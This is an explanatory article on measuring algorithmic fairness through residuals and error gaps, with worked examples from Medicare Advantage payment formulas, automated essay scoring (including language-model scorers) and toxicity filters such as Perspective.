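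Black patients at the hospital had more chronic illnesses, so a single cutoff in the real program would usually produce unequal error rates, as with COMPAS, even if the algorithm measured illness equally well in both groups.

Correcting the residuals can also change who is above a cutoff. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a disease risk score that relied partly on family history, which was underreported to different degrees across races. A version without race underpredicted Black participants' risk. Adding race improved calibration and increased Black participants from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk.

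### How insurers gain from a residual

Payments to insurers don't depend on a score cutoff. An insurer that is paid $2,000 too little for a patient loses that amount whether the patient's care costs $5,000 or $50,000, so health economists usually judge payment formulas by their residuals.

The largest American example is Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, which is the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicare Advantage covers more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries and accounts for over $450 billion a year, according to *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025). The government pays each plan a set amount per enrollee that depends on the predicted cost of that person's care.

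The formula is a linear regression. *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined By Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment* (2021) gives a version of it:

spending = age and sex + health conditions + county + error

The health conditions come from the previous year's diagnoses. Johnson (2026), in *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, gives the example of a 74-year-old woman with complicated diabetes and vascular disease. The formula adds $4,170 for her age, sex and circumstances, $1,753 for diabetes and $4,804 for vascular disease, which total $10,727. Dividing by the average of $10,558 gives her a risk score of 1.016.

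Johnson, who presented this work to MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, points out that errors for individuals are expected. These errors should balance out across each plan's enrollees, so that the plan's mean residual is zero.

Health economists use two versions of the mean residual, both of which Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, define:

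net compensation = average predicted spending − average actual spending
predictive ratio = total predicted spending / total actual spending

Net compensation is the mean residual with its sign reversed, so a negative figure means the formula underpredicts. A predictive ratio below 1 also means the formula underpredicts, but it expresses the gap as a proportion instead of in dollars.

In Zink and Rose's example, people with mental health or substance use disorders cost $10,000 on average, but the formula predicts $8,000. Suppose an insurer covers 20 of them and 80 other people. The others cost $5,000 each, and the formula predicts $5,500.

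| | 20 people with a disorder | 80 others |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual spending | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Average predicted spending | $8,000 | $5,500 |
| Mean residual | +$2,000 | −$500 |
| Net compensation | −$2,000 | +$500 |
| Predictive ratio | 0.80 | 1.10 |

The insurer loses $40,000 on the first group and gains $40,000 on the second, so it breaks even. If ten people with a disorder leave for another company, the insurer makes a $20,000 profit and its competitor takes on the loss. Zink and Rose cite evidence that insurers respond to this incentive by changing which drugs, services and doctors they cover, so that their plans appeal less to underpredicted groups. Underprediction therefore benefits insurers that avoid an underpredicted group and hurts both the group and the insurers that serve it well.

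Plans can also change their enrollees' risk scores. In another of Johnson's examples, two plans have equally healthy enrollees, but one records more diagnoses, which raises its average risk score from 1.035 to 1.085 and its rebate from $88 to $120. It can spend the rebate on extra benefits to attract customers.

The government fits the formula to people in traditional Medicare, so small residuals there do not guarantee small residuals in private plans. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14%) more on Medicare Advantage enrollees in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. It concludes that the formula sets payments too high because private plans record diagnoses more intensively and attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict.

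### Training with a condition on group residuals

Zink and Rose tried to reduce the underpayment for people with mental health and substance use disorders by changing how the regression is fitted. They rejected equal average predictions as a goal because these patients cost much more to treat, so equal payments would be unfair to both groups. They compared five methods with ordinary linear regression, also called ordinary least squares:

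minimize Σ(Y − S)²

One of the existing methods adds a constraint that the group's average prediction must equal its average spending:

minimize Σ(Y − S)², subject to E[S | group] = E[Y | group]

One of their new methods adds a penalty that grows with the underprediction:

minimize Σ(Y − S)² + λ × E[Y − S | group]

A larger λ gives the group's residual more weight relative to overall accuracy. A third method, following Calders and colleagues (2013), instead penalizes the square of the residual difference.

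They tested the methods on 100,000 people with private insurance, using age, sex and 62 health conditions from 2015 to predict spending in 2016. About 14% had a mental health or substance use disorder. Their spending averaged $11,520, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. R² is the share of the variation in spending that a formula explains.

| Method | R² | Predictive ratio, disorder | Net compensation, disorder | Net compensation, others |
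|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 12.9% | 0.837 | −$1,872 | +$293 |
| Penalty on squared residual difference | 12.8% | 0.895 | −$1,208 | +$188 |
| Penalty on underprediction | 12.5% | 0.980 | −$232 | +$34 |
| Constraint on the average | 12.4% | 0.996 | −$46 | +$4 |

The constraint removed 98% of the underpayment and reduced R² by only 4%, or half a percentage point. Under ordinary least squares, the $5,640 gap in actual spending consisted of a $3,475 difference in average predictions and a $2,165 difference in average residuals. By the identity, these two differences must add up to the gap in actual spending, so when the constraint cut the residual difference to $50, the difference in average predictions rose to $5,590.

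The penalty on underprediction has to be tuned carefully. Since it isn't squared, it becomes negative when the formula overpredicts, so overpaying the group lowers the total that the regression minimizes. At three times the best value of λ, the formula overpaid by a large amount and R² fell to 9%. The constraint also often reduced R² below zero in simulations where the regression had the wrong form, which is worse than predicting the same average for everyone.

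Both methods control only the group's average. Fewer than a fifth of the people with a disorder had a diagnosis that the formula counted as a mental health or substance use condition. To correct the average, the regression raised payments for the counted conditions, including a 180% increase for schizophrenia. The regression could therefore overpay for some people with a disorder while still underpaying for others whose diagnoses don't count.

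### Whether Medicare should remove its racial residuals

A more accurate prediction means a higher payment in the case of mental illness, but often a lower one in the case of race in Medicare. The study behind Reitsma and colleagues' policy brief, *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025), fitted an approximation of Medicare's formula to data on 4.4 million people aged 65 and over who were in traditional Medicare and not also on Medicaid.

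| | Actual spending | Predicted spending | Net compensation | Predictive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $8,557 | $8,428 | −$129 | 0.98 |
| Black | $7,734 | $8,425 | +$691 | 1.09 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | $7,638 | +$1,088 | 1.17 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $5,868 | $7,381 | +$1,513 | 1.26 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | $9,043 | $8,595 | −$448 | 0.95 |

The average predictions for white and Black people differ by only $3, so nearly the whole $823 gap in their actual spending shows up as a difference in residuals. The formula looks biased in favor of Black patients if judged by residuals alone. But the two groups had about the same average number of diagnosed conditions, and Reitsma and colleagues think Black patients' lower spending probably reflects barriers to getting care.

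*Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (2023), by McWilliams and colleagues, found that Medicare's formula overpredicted spending for Black and Hispanic people by $376 to $1,264 a year, even though their health was worse than that of white people after risk adjustment. McWilliams and colleagues argue that predicting spending accurately is the wrong goal, because payments that match low spending can make it permanent. They would set payments above current spending for groups that receive too little care, so that plans have a reason to attract people in those groups.

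Medicare could remove the residuals by adding race to the regression, since least squares would then make each racial group's average prediction equal its average spending. But in the data above, this would cut the average payment for a Black patient by $691. Adding other measures of disadvantage could have a similar effect. Tradeoffs' *How a Medicare Payment Fix Could Worsen Disparities*, citing McWilliams and colleagues, reports that Medicare spent $85 less on people who had not finished high school than on others in the same county.

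Reitsma and colleagues instead tested ways to raise payments. They estimated what other groups would spend if they used care as white people of similar age, health and location do. Meeting these targets took $518 more per Black person and $513 more per Hispanic person than current payments. Constrained regression met them while lowering the formula's fit by less than 0.1 percentage points. It pays more for conditions that are common in the targeted groups, so patients of other races with those conditions benefit too. The Netherlands already uses constrained regression to ensure fair payment for people with several chronic illnesses.

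One weakness of this approach is that a plan may keep the extra money. Reitsma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how insurers would respond, and that other policies would have to ensure that the money improves care.

A group average can also hide underpayment for the people who need care most. *Assessing the MA Risk-Adjustment Model’s Accuracy Among Subpopulations*, an analysis by the consultancy Avalere, found a predictive ratio of 1.01 for Black people overall, but 0.91 for Black people with heart failure, vascular disease or chronic lung disease. For white people with the same illnesses it was 0.99. Among people with at least five conditions, the formula underpredicted spending for Black people and overpredicted it for white people. Plans would therefore profit from healthier Black enrollees and lose money on many of the sickest, so overpaying for Black people on average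 gives plans little reason to attract those who are seriously ill.

Avalere's overall ratio for Black people is lower than the 1.09 in the table, perhaps because Avalere included people who were also on Medicaid. The formula's ratio of predicted to actual costs was lower for Black people on Medicaid than for other Black people.

More sophisticated algorithms have the same problem. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, trained a model on the same data as Medicare's formula and judged it by overall fit, rank correlation, sensitivity and specificity. None of these measures shows whether payments match spending on average within a group. If a group's spending is low because its members can't get care, a more accurate model will reproduce the shortfall more closely.

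A better label or better inputs could help more. *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid* argues that payments should cover the cost of meeting people's needs instead of mirroring past spending that may have been unfair. Massachusetts has included social factors in its Medicaid payments since 2016. McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2025), in *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment*, propose asking patients about their health, because health plans have less influence over survey answers than over recorded diagnoses. They consider the idea promising but say it needs further development.

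MedPAC is also considering fitting the formula to records from private plans instead of traditional Medicare. Johnson expects this to make payments to plans more accurate, although plans would still gain by recording more diagnoses. The label would then be private plans' spending. If those plans provide too little care to some groups, the new formula would treat the resulting low spending as the correct amount to pay.

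## Automated essay scoring: the gap between machine and human marks

In an essay test, the label is itself a judgment, because the scoring engine is built to predict the mark a trained human rater would give. Testing organizations therefore judge an engine mainly by comparing its scores with human marks. In spring 2024, Texas students wrote 9.7 million answers in the state's reading and language arts tests. A machine alone scored about 72% of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Among other things, the state checks the engine's average gap from human marks, overall and by student group.

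### Flagging groups by their average gap

For each group, testers subtract the human mark from the machine score, average the results and divide by a standard deviation:

standardized mean difference = (average machine score − average human mark) / standard deviation of human marks

A positive figure means the machine gives the group higher marks than human raters do. The mean residual in earlier sections has the opposite sign because it subtracts the score from the label. Skeem and Lowenkamp used the same name for the gap between two groups' risk scores, but here it refers to the gap between machine and human marks for one group.

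Suppose human marks average 3.0 across all test takers, with a standard deviation of 1.0. One group averages 2.60 from human raters and 2.73 from the machine, so its standardized mean difference is +0.13.

Most testing programs judge such figures by limits that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012 at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and GRE tests. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports their limit for all test takers together as 0.15. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) reports a limit of 0.10 for a single group, above which further evaluation is needed. The group in the example would need further evaluation under this rule.

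Williamson, Xi and Breyer also asked for a correlation of at least 0.70 between machine scores and human marks. Casabianca and colleagues explain that at 0.70 the engine accounts for about half of the variation in marks. They call the 0.15 limit a rule of thumb and give no comparable reason for it.

The result also depends on how testers standardize. Loukina and colleagues convert machine scores and human marks into standard deviations from their respective averages, then subtract. Suppose the machine scores in the example average 3.05 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The group is then 0.40 standard deviations below average on both scales, so its standardized mean difference is zero and it passes this version of the test, despite failing the other.

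Neither version requires groups to have equal average scores. In *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, a statement of ETS's principles, Matthew Johnson (2025) asks only that an algorithm not favor a group beyond what differences in the tested skill explain. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) found notable gaps between machine and human scores for some demographic groups on the GRE.

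### Three measures that can disagree

Loukina and colleagues argue that the standardized mean difference mixes up several kinds of unfairness, and they propose three measures to separate them. If S is the machine score and H the human mark:

- Overall score accuracy compares the squared error, (S − H)², across groups.
- Overall score difference compares the average error, S − H. It corresponds to the residual difference with the sign reversed.
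- Conditional score difference compares S − H among people with the same human mark. Like equalized odds, it checks whether people with the same label get the same treatment.

Each measure is an R², the share of the variation in error that group membership explains, so zero means no difference between groups. For the conditional difference, it is the share beyond what the human mark already explains.

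The measures were tested on 26,710 spoken answers from an English test, with equal numbers of speakers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Human raters had marked each answer from 1 to 4. The main engine used 77 features of pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary. A second version had a separate model for each native language. A third kept only the 34 features that differed least between the language groups when answers had the same human mark.

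| Engine | Correlation with human marks | Accuracy | Average error | Error at the same human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | 0.71 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Separate model for each language | 0.72 | 0.3% | Not significant | 13.5% |
| 34 features | 0.67 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The separate models have the smallest average error of the three but the largest error among speakers with the same human mark. Each centers its predictions on its own language group's average, which removes the average error. But two people who speak equally well can then get different scores because their native languages differ. The engine with 34 features shows the reverse pattern.

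Comparing only people with the same human mark can also reverse the direction of the gap. The main engine's average error was 0.11 points lower for German speakers than for Spanish speakers, but 0.16 points higher among people with the same human mark. For Japanese speakers, the average error did not differ significantly from that for Spanish speakers, but it was 0.33 points lower at equal marks.

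### How bunching moves whole groups

An engine trained to minimize squared error predicts a score close to the average when an answer's score is uncertain. It therefore scores weak answers too high and strong answers too low.

To isolate this effect, Loukina and colleagues built an artificial engine whose only input was the human mark plus random noise, so it had no information about anyone's language. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with human marks. The average for German speakers, who had earned the top human mark on 41% of their answers, fell from 3.35 under human marking to 3.16 under the engine. The average for Japanese speakers, who had received a human mark of 1 or 2 on 63% of their answers, rose. The standardized mean differences were −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, both outside the limit.

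The size of the effect can be predicted. If a machine score depends on group only through the human mark, and both are in standard deviations, then:

standardized mean difference = −(1 − r) × d

Here r is the correlation between machine scores and human marks, and d is how far the group's average human mark lies above the overall average. German speakers averaged about 0.79 standard deviations above the overall average, so the formula gives −0.17 × 0.79 = −0.13. For an engine that assigns scores at random, r is zero and the formula gives −0.79, while Loukina and colleagues measured −0.78.

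The two ETS limits can therefore conflict. If human marks are accurate, an engine that only just reaches a correlation of 0.70 will exceed the 0.10 limit for any group whose average mark is more than a third of a standard deviation from the overall average, even if it treats everyone alike.

When Loukina and colleagues drew a sample in which every language group had the same distribution of human marks, the artificial engine's gaps shrank to less than 0.02. They conclude that searching for quirks in how such an engine handles German speakers would waste effort. Its developers should instead make it more accurate, especially at the ends of the scale. German speakers still lose out if anyone compares their new scores with old ones.

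Average error can also make a bad engine look good. Another artificial engine ignored the answers and predicted marks only from test takers' native country and the country where they took the test. Language explained 0.2% of the variation in its errors, but 20.7% once the human mark was held constant.

### How noisy human marks create a gap

These comparisons treat the human mark as correct, but two raters' marks for the same answers in this data had a correlation of only 0.66. Casabianca and colleagues define an answer's true score as the average mark it would get from many raters. A single mark is a noisy measure of that true score, which causes the same problem as an unreliable admissions test.

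Suppose 60% of the variation in human marks within each of two groups comes from true scores and the rest is luck. The groups' average true scores are 3.4 and 2.4. Among answers with a human mark of 3, the expected true scores are:

Higher-scoring group: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3.4 = 3.16
Lower-scoring group: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 2.76

An engine that gave every answer its true score would have an average error of zero in both groups, but it would appear to favor the first group by 0.40 points among people with the same human mark.

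This could explain much of the conditional gap in the speaking test. A correlation of 0.66 between raters implies a reliability of about 0.58 within each language group. After allowing for bunching, an unbiased engine would score German speakers about 0.14 points higher than Spanish speakers with the same human mark, and Japanese speakers about 0.20 points lower. The observed gaps were 0.16 and 0.33. On this rough estimate, noise accounts for almost all of the German speakers' advantage, but some of the Japanese speakers' shortfall is probably real. The standardized mean difference for Japanese speakers was −0.26, although bunching should have raised the scores of a low-scoring group.

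Noise is also a problem for the engine with 34 features. For the reason just given, a feature that measured proficiency very well would differ between languages at equal human marks, so the developers might have thrown out some of their best features.

Having several raters mark each answer reduces the noise. Even if only a sample of answers has two marks, researchers can correct for the noise by dividing the machine's correlation with human marks by the square root of the correlation between raters. This estimates the machine's correlation with true scores, which for the main speaking engine is 0.71 / √0.66 = 0.87. But extra raters remove only random error. If most raters mark down a particular accent or style of argument, the true score contains that bias too.

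### Language models as essay scorers

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (July 2026), Gayed tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight language model from Google. A version fine-tuned on 480 essays scored 12,100 others from the TOEFL, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed compared the machine scores of essays that human raters had put in the same band. The gaps below are in standard deviations of the machine scores within a band.

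| First language | Machine score relative to others in the same band | Essays rated high by humans |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61% |
| French | +0.32 | 42% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 42% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 36% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 32% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23% |

These gaps are large enough to change an essay's band. Among essays that human raters placed in the high band, the model gave a lower band to 48% of those by Japanese speakers and 14% of those by German speakers. If only the high band is a pass, these are false negative rates.

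Gayed found no sign that the gaps came from the mix of languages in the fine-tuning essays. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of these essays (56 and 52), but their gaps had opposite signs. Gayed does not determine whether the model is biased or is detecting real differences in quality within a band.

The groups fall in almost the same order by gap as by human results, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Coarse bands and noisy marks would produce this pattern without any bias, since essays from a stronger group tend to sit higher within a band. But in the middle band, the model scored speakers of the four European languages 0.33 points higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and the width of the band accounts for only about 0.1 points of this if each group's human marks follow a bell curve. The rest must come from noise in the human marks, bias in the model,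 or both, and separating them would require each rater's original marks.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (June 2026), a study of French essays, applied all three of Loukina and colleagues' measures and found no bias by gender, language or task in its main data. Differences by language appeared only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly, where language explained up to 20% of the variation in squared error. This pattern also suggests noisy human marks as a possible cause, but chance in a smaller sample could produce it too.

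Two other studies used DistilBERT, a much smaller and older language model. In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), average machine scores were higher than human marks across demographic groups, and giving the model students' demographic data raised the machine scores further. An equal shift for every group could push them all over the 0.10 limit without changing the gaps between them. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, Debelak and Ziegler (2026) propose checking that the average error is near zero in each subgroup. They compared essay topics instead of demographic groups and found signs of unfairness, which matters if students answer different questions.

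In an earlier study, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 TOEFL essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. Gayed reports that it scored all four groups higher than human raters did, and that only the Spanish speakers' results met ETS's limits. The standardized mean difference for German speakers was +0.29. Bunching cannot explain this, because it would lower the scores of a strong group like the German speakers.

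Warr avoided the problem of noisy marks by giving ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the student. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports that the scores changed with the student's described race, social class and schooling. These results may not hold for newer models. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on student selection in which the size and direction of bias varied between versions of a model.

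### What a tenth of a standard deviation does at a pass mark

A group with a gap of exactly 0.10 just passes the ETS rule. How much the gap harms its members depends on where the pass mark is. Suppose a group's human marks are correct and follow a bell curve, and the machine's scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8 with the human marks. The table shows what happens if the machine also scores everyone in the group 0.1 standard deviations too low. Wrong fails are the share of people who should pass but don't.

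| Pass mark, relative to the group's average | Pass rate, no gap | Pass rate, with gap | Wrong fails, no gap | Wrong fails, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 97.7% | 97.1% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 84.1% | 81.6% | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| At the average | 50.0% | 46.0% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% | 13.6% | 38.5% | 44.2% |

The pass rate falls most when the pass mark is at the group's average, because more people score close to it. One person in 25 then fails because of the gap. The wrong-fail rate rises most on the hardest test, where few people deserve to pass and most of those who do are only just good enough.

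Within a group, the gap mainly harms people whose human marks are near the pass mark. If the pass mark is set at the average, the gap raises the chance of failing from 50% to 57% for someone whose human mark equals the pass mark, and from 0.4% to 0.6% for someone two standard deviations above it.

On tests with several items, the effect of a gap between machine and human marks can be abrupt. Casabianca and colleagues raised the machine scores on one writing item in a test that helps decide which schoolchildren need extra English lessons. In a shortened version of the test, the item was worth 8.7% of the points. Raising its scores by about 0.4 standard deviations had almost no effect, and 98.6% of students stayed at the performance level that human marking would have given them. At about 0.6 standard deviations, this fell to 92.2%, probably because many students had the same total just below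 a cutoff. The share of students at the lowest level fell from 37% to 30%. This could do harm, since a child whose score is too high may miss out on lessons.

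## Toxicity filters: comparing scores among comments with the same label

Websites use toxicity filters to find abusive comments. Like essay-scoring engines, these filters learn to reproduce human ratings. The best known is Perspective, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

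Users soon found that harmless comments got high toxicity scores if they named certain groups. Fortune (2017) reported a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman" and a very low score for "I am a man". Jigsaw's slides, published by Data Council, list a score of 0.82 for a sentence announcing a gay and lesbian film festival and 0.46 for one defining a Muslim as someone who follows Islam.

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) traced the problem to the training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They studied a filter trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so by these figures more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic. The filter learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

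### Who is mentioned and who is writing

Here a group consists of all comments that mention a particular identity, whoever wrote them, and not of the people being scored as in the earlier cases. Dixon and colleagues chose this definition because websites rarely know the race, religion or sexuality of their commenters.

Both types of error can therefore hurt the same group, because false positives remove harmless comments about gay people, often written by gay people, and false negatives leave abuse of gay people online. The harm also depends on how the website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues describe a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. If the filter overrates harmless comments containing the word "gay", those comments appear sooner and others wait longer.

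Bias against writers needs a separate test. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that adding explicit or implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to a text could change whether language models classified it as hateful.

### Three AUCs and two equality gaps

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed five measures that compare comments mentioning a group with all other comments, called the "background". Toxic comments are positives and harmless ones are negatives.

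Three of the measures use the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a random harmless comment scores lower than a random toxic one. They differ in where the two comments come from:

Subgroup AUC = P(harmless, group < toxic, group)
BPSN AUC = P(harmless, group < toxic, background)
BNSP AUC = P(harmless, background < toxic, group)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP stands for "background negative, subgroup positive". A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives in the subgroup, because its harmless comments often score higher than toxic comments from the background. A low BNSP AUC suggests false negatives in the subgroup.

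The other two measures, the average equality gaps, compare comments with the same label:

Negative equality gap = P(harmless, group > harmless, background) − ½
Positive equality gap = P(toxic, group > toxic, background) − ½

Ties count as half in all five measures. The equality gaps run from −0.5 to +0.5, and a positive gap means the group's comments tend to score higher. The paper also defines the gaps by an integral with the opposite sign, but its results use the sign convention described here.

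Here are ten invented scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.25, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.90 |

To calculate each measure, we count pairs:

| Measure | Pairs that meet the condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| BPSN AUC | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| BNSP AUC | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| Negative equality gap | 5 of 6 | +0.33 |
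| Positive equality gap | 4 of 6 | +0.17 |

The harmless comment that scores 0.70 lowers both the subgroup AUC and the BPSN AUC. Any threshold low enough to flag the toxic background comment that scores 0.60 would also flag this harmless one.

### Ranks, averages and thresholds

The equality gaps depend only on the order of the scores. The difference in average scores among comments with the same label, which is the gap in generalized error rates, also depends on how large the scores are. In the example, harmless comments average 0.475 in the group and 0.20 in the background, a difference of 0.275.

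If the score of 0.70 fell to 0.40, the difference in averages would shrink to 0.125, but the negative equality gap would stay at +0.33 because the order of the harmless comments would not change. If the group's harmless comments instead scored 0.08 and 0.87, the difference in averages would still be 0.275, but the equality gap would be zero. So Borkan and colleagues are wrong to say that a gap of zero implies the two sets of scores have the same mean.

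Both statistics average the same thing, the gap in false positive rates between the group and the background, over many thresholds:

- The difference in average scores spaces the thresholds evenly from 0 to 1.
- The negative equality gap places a threshold at the score of each harmless background comment.

The same holds for toxic comments, with true positive rates. Both statistics must therefore be zero for a filter that satisfies equalized odds at every threshold, which makes them threshold-free versions of equalized odds. But they can also be zero for a filter that violates equalized odds, because gaps at low and high thresholds can cancel, as they do with the scores of 0.08 and 0.87.

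Most harmless comments score close to zero, so the negative equality gap gives most weight to thresholds that no moderator would use. The gap can be large even if the filter separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly. Bias measures are often sensitive to design choices like this. Czarnowska (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found that such choices could explain why the measures disagreed.

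### Why the plain mean difference misleads

In the comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, human raters found some subjects far more toxic than others:

| Comments mentioning | Share toxic |
|---|---|
| Any subject or none | 8.0% |
| Women | 13.7% |
| Men | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 22.8% |
| Gay people | 28.4% |

A perfect filter would flag 28.4% of the comments mentioning gay people and 15.0% of those mentioning men, a mean difference of 13 points. A website could remove this difference only by leaving up abuse of gay people or deleting harmless comments about men.

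*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared four commercial filters mainly by differences in selection rates. Google's filter looked the fairest, almost as fair as flagging comments at random, but it also flagged more comments than the others, partly because some of its categories have little to do with safety. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's filter wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless comments in a sample of online comments, compared with 3% for Perspective. A filter that flags most comments about every group will have similar selection rates across groups, even if it is inaccurate.

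### Perspective before and after a correction

To correct the bias, Jigsaw added harmless text containing the overrepresented words to the training data. Dixon and colleagues first tried this by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to 127,820 comments, which brought the share of toxic examples for each word into line with the overall share. The AUC on sentences naming different groups rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed.

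An earlier measure of bias, the "pinned AUC", is calculated on an equal mix of comments from one group and from the whole dataset. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* that it can overstate or understate bias when groups differ in their share of toxic comments. The newer AUCs avoid this because they compare harmless comments with toxic ones, however many there are of each.

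Borkan and colleagues used the new measures to compare Perspective's first version with its sixth, which included the correction. One test used 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting 50 identity terms into templates.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative equality gap, first | Negative equality gap, sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
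| Gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| Black | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.26 | +0.32 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. The subgroup AUC for this word was still 0.98, because the filter raised the scores of both harmless and toxic sentences containing it. The correction removed most of the overlap with toxic sentences' scores, but harmless sentences with these words still scored higher than other harmless sentences.

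The second test used 1.8 million real comments that raters had labeled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, raters also marked which groups the comment mentioned. The filters did worse on these comments than on the artificial sentences, and they were most biased on comments mentioning Black, gay or Jewish people. The sixth version improved mainly on comments under 100 characters, where the imbalance in the training data had been largest.

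### Calibration gaps behind a good overall figure

None of the five measures can detect poor calibration. Squaring every score would turn a 0.8 into 0.64 but leave all five measures unchanged, because they depend only on the order of the scores.

Surana (2026) therefore measured calibration separately in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*. Surana trained the small language model DistilBERT on 160,000 of the comments collected by Borkan and colleagues and tested it on another 20,000. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between the mean score and the share of toxic comments in each of 15 score bands, with each band weighted by its number of comments.

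The error was 0.013 overall and 0.010 for comments that mentioned no group. It was much higher for every group tested, ranging from 0.039 for comments mentioning women to 0.144 for those mentioning Jewish people. The overall error was still low because 91% of the test comments mentioned no group.

Part of this difference may come from the size of the groups. The test included 83 comments mentioning Jewish people, so some bands contained very few. If a perfectly calibrated filter put half of the 83 in the lowest band and spread the rest evenly over the other 14, chance alone would produce a calibration error of about 0.1. Surana's confidence intervals do not remove this effect, because resampling a small group adds more noise of the same kind. Because the calibration error ignores sign, it also hides whether the filter overpredicts or underpredicts toxicity, which a mean residual for each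 group would show.

The effects of different training methods are harder to attribute to chance. Surana compared ordinary training with two methods meant to make the filter fairer. One gives more weight to comments from rare groups, and the other, Group DRO, concentrates on the group the model currently handles worst. The table covers comments mentioning white people, and the last column is their calibration error minus that of comments mentioning no group.

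| Training | BPSN AUC | Average score, harmless | Harmless scoring above 0.9 | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.5% | +0.08 |
| Reweighted | 0.88 | 0.13 | 10.4% | +0.23 |
| Group DRO | 0.87 | 0.25 | 9.3% | +0.02 |

Reweighting improved the BPSN AUC and lowered the average score of harmless comments, so the filter became fairer by both measures. But the share of harmless comments scoring above 0.9 rose from about one in 200 to one in ten, so a website that automatically deleted comments above that score would wrongly remove far more of them. Group DRO nearly eliminated the calibration gap, but only by raising the error for comments that mention no group from 0.01 to 0.12.

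No imperfect filter can satisfy both calibration and the comparisons within each label, for the reason Kleinberg and colleagues gave. Suppose a filter is calibrated within groups and toxic comments average 0.70 in every group. If p is the share of a group's comments that are toxic, its harmless comments must average 0.30 × p / (1 − p). That average is 0.03 for comments in general, 8% of which are toxic, and 0.12 for comments mentioning gay people, 28% of which are toxic.

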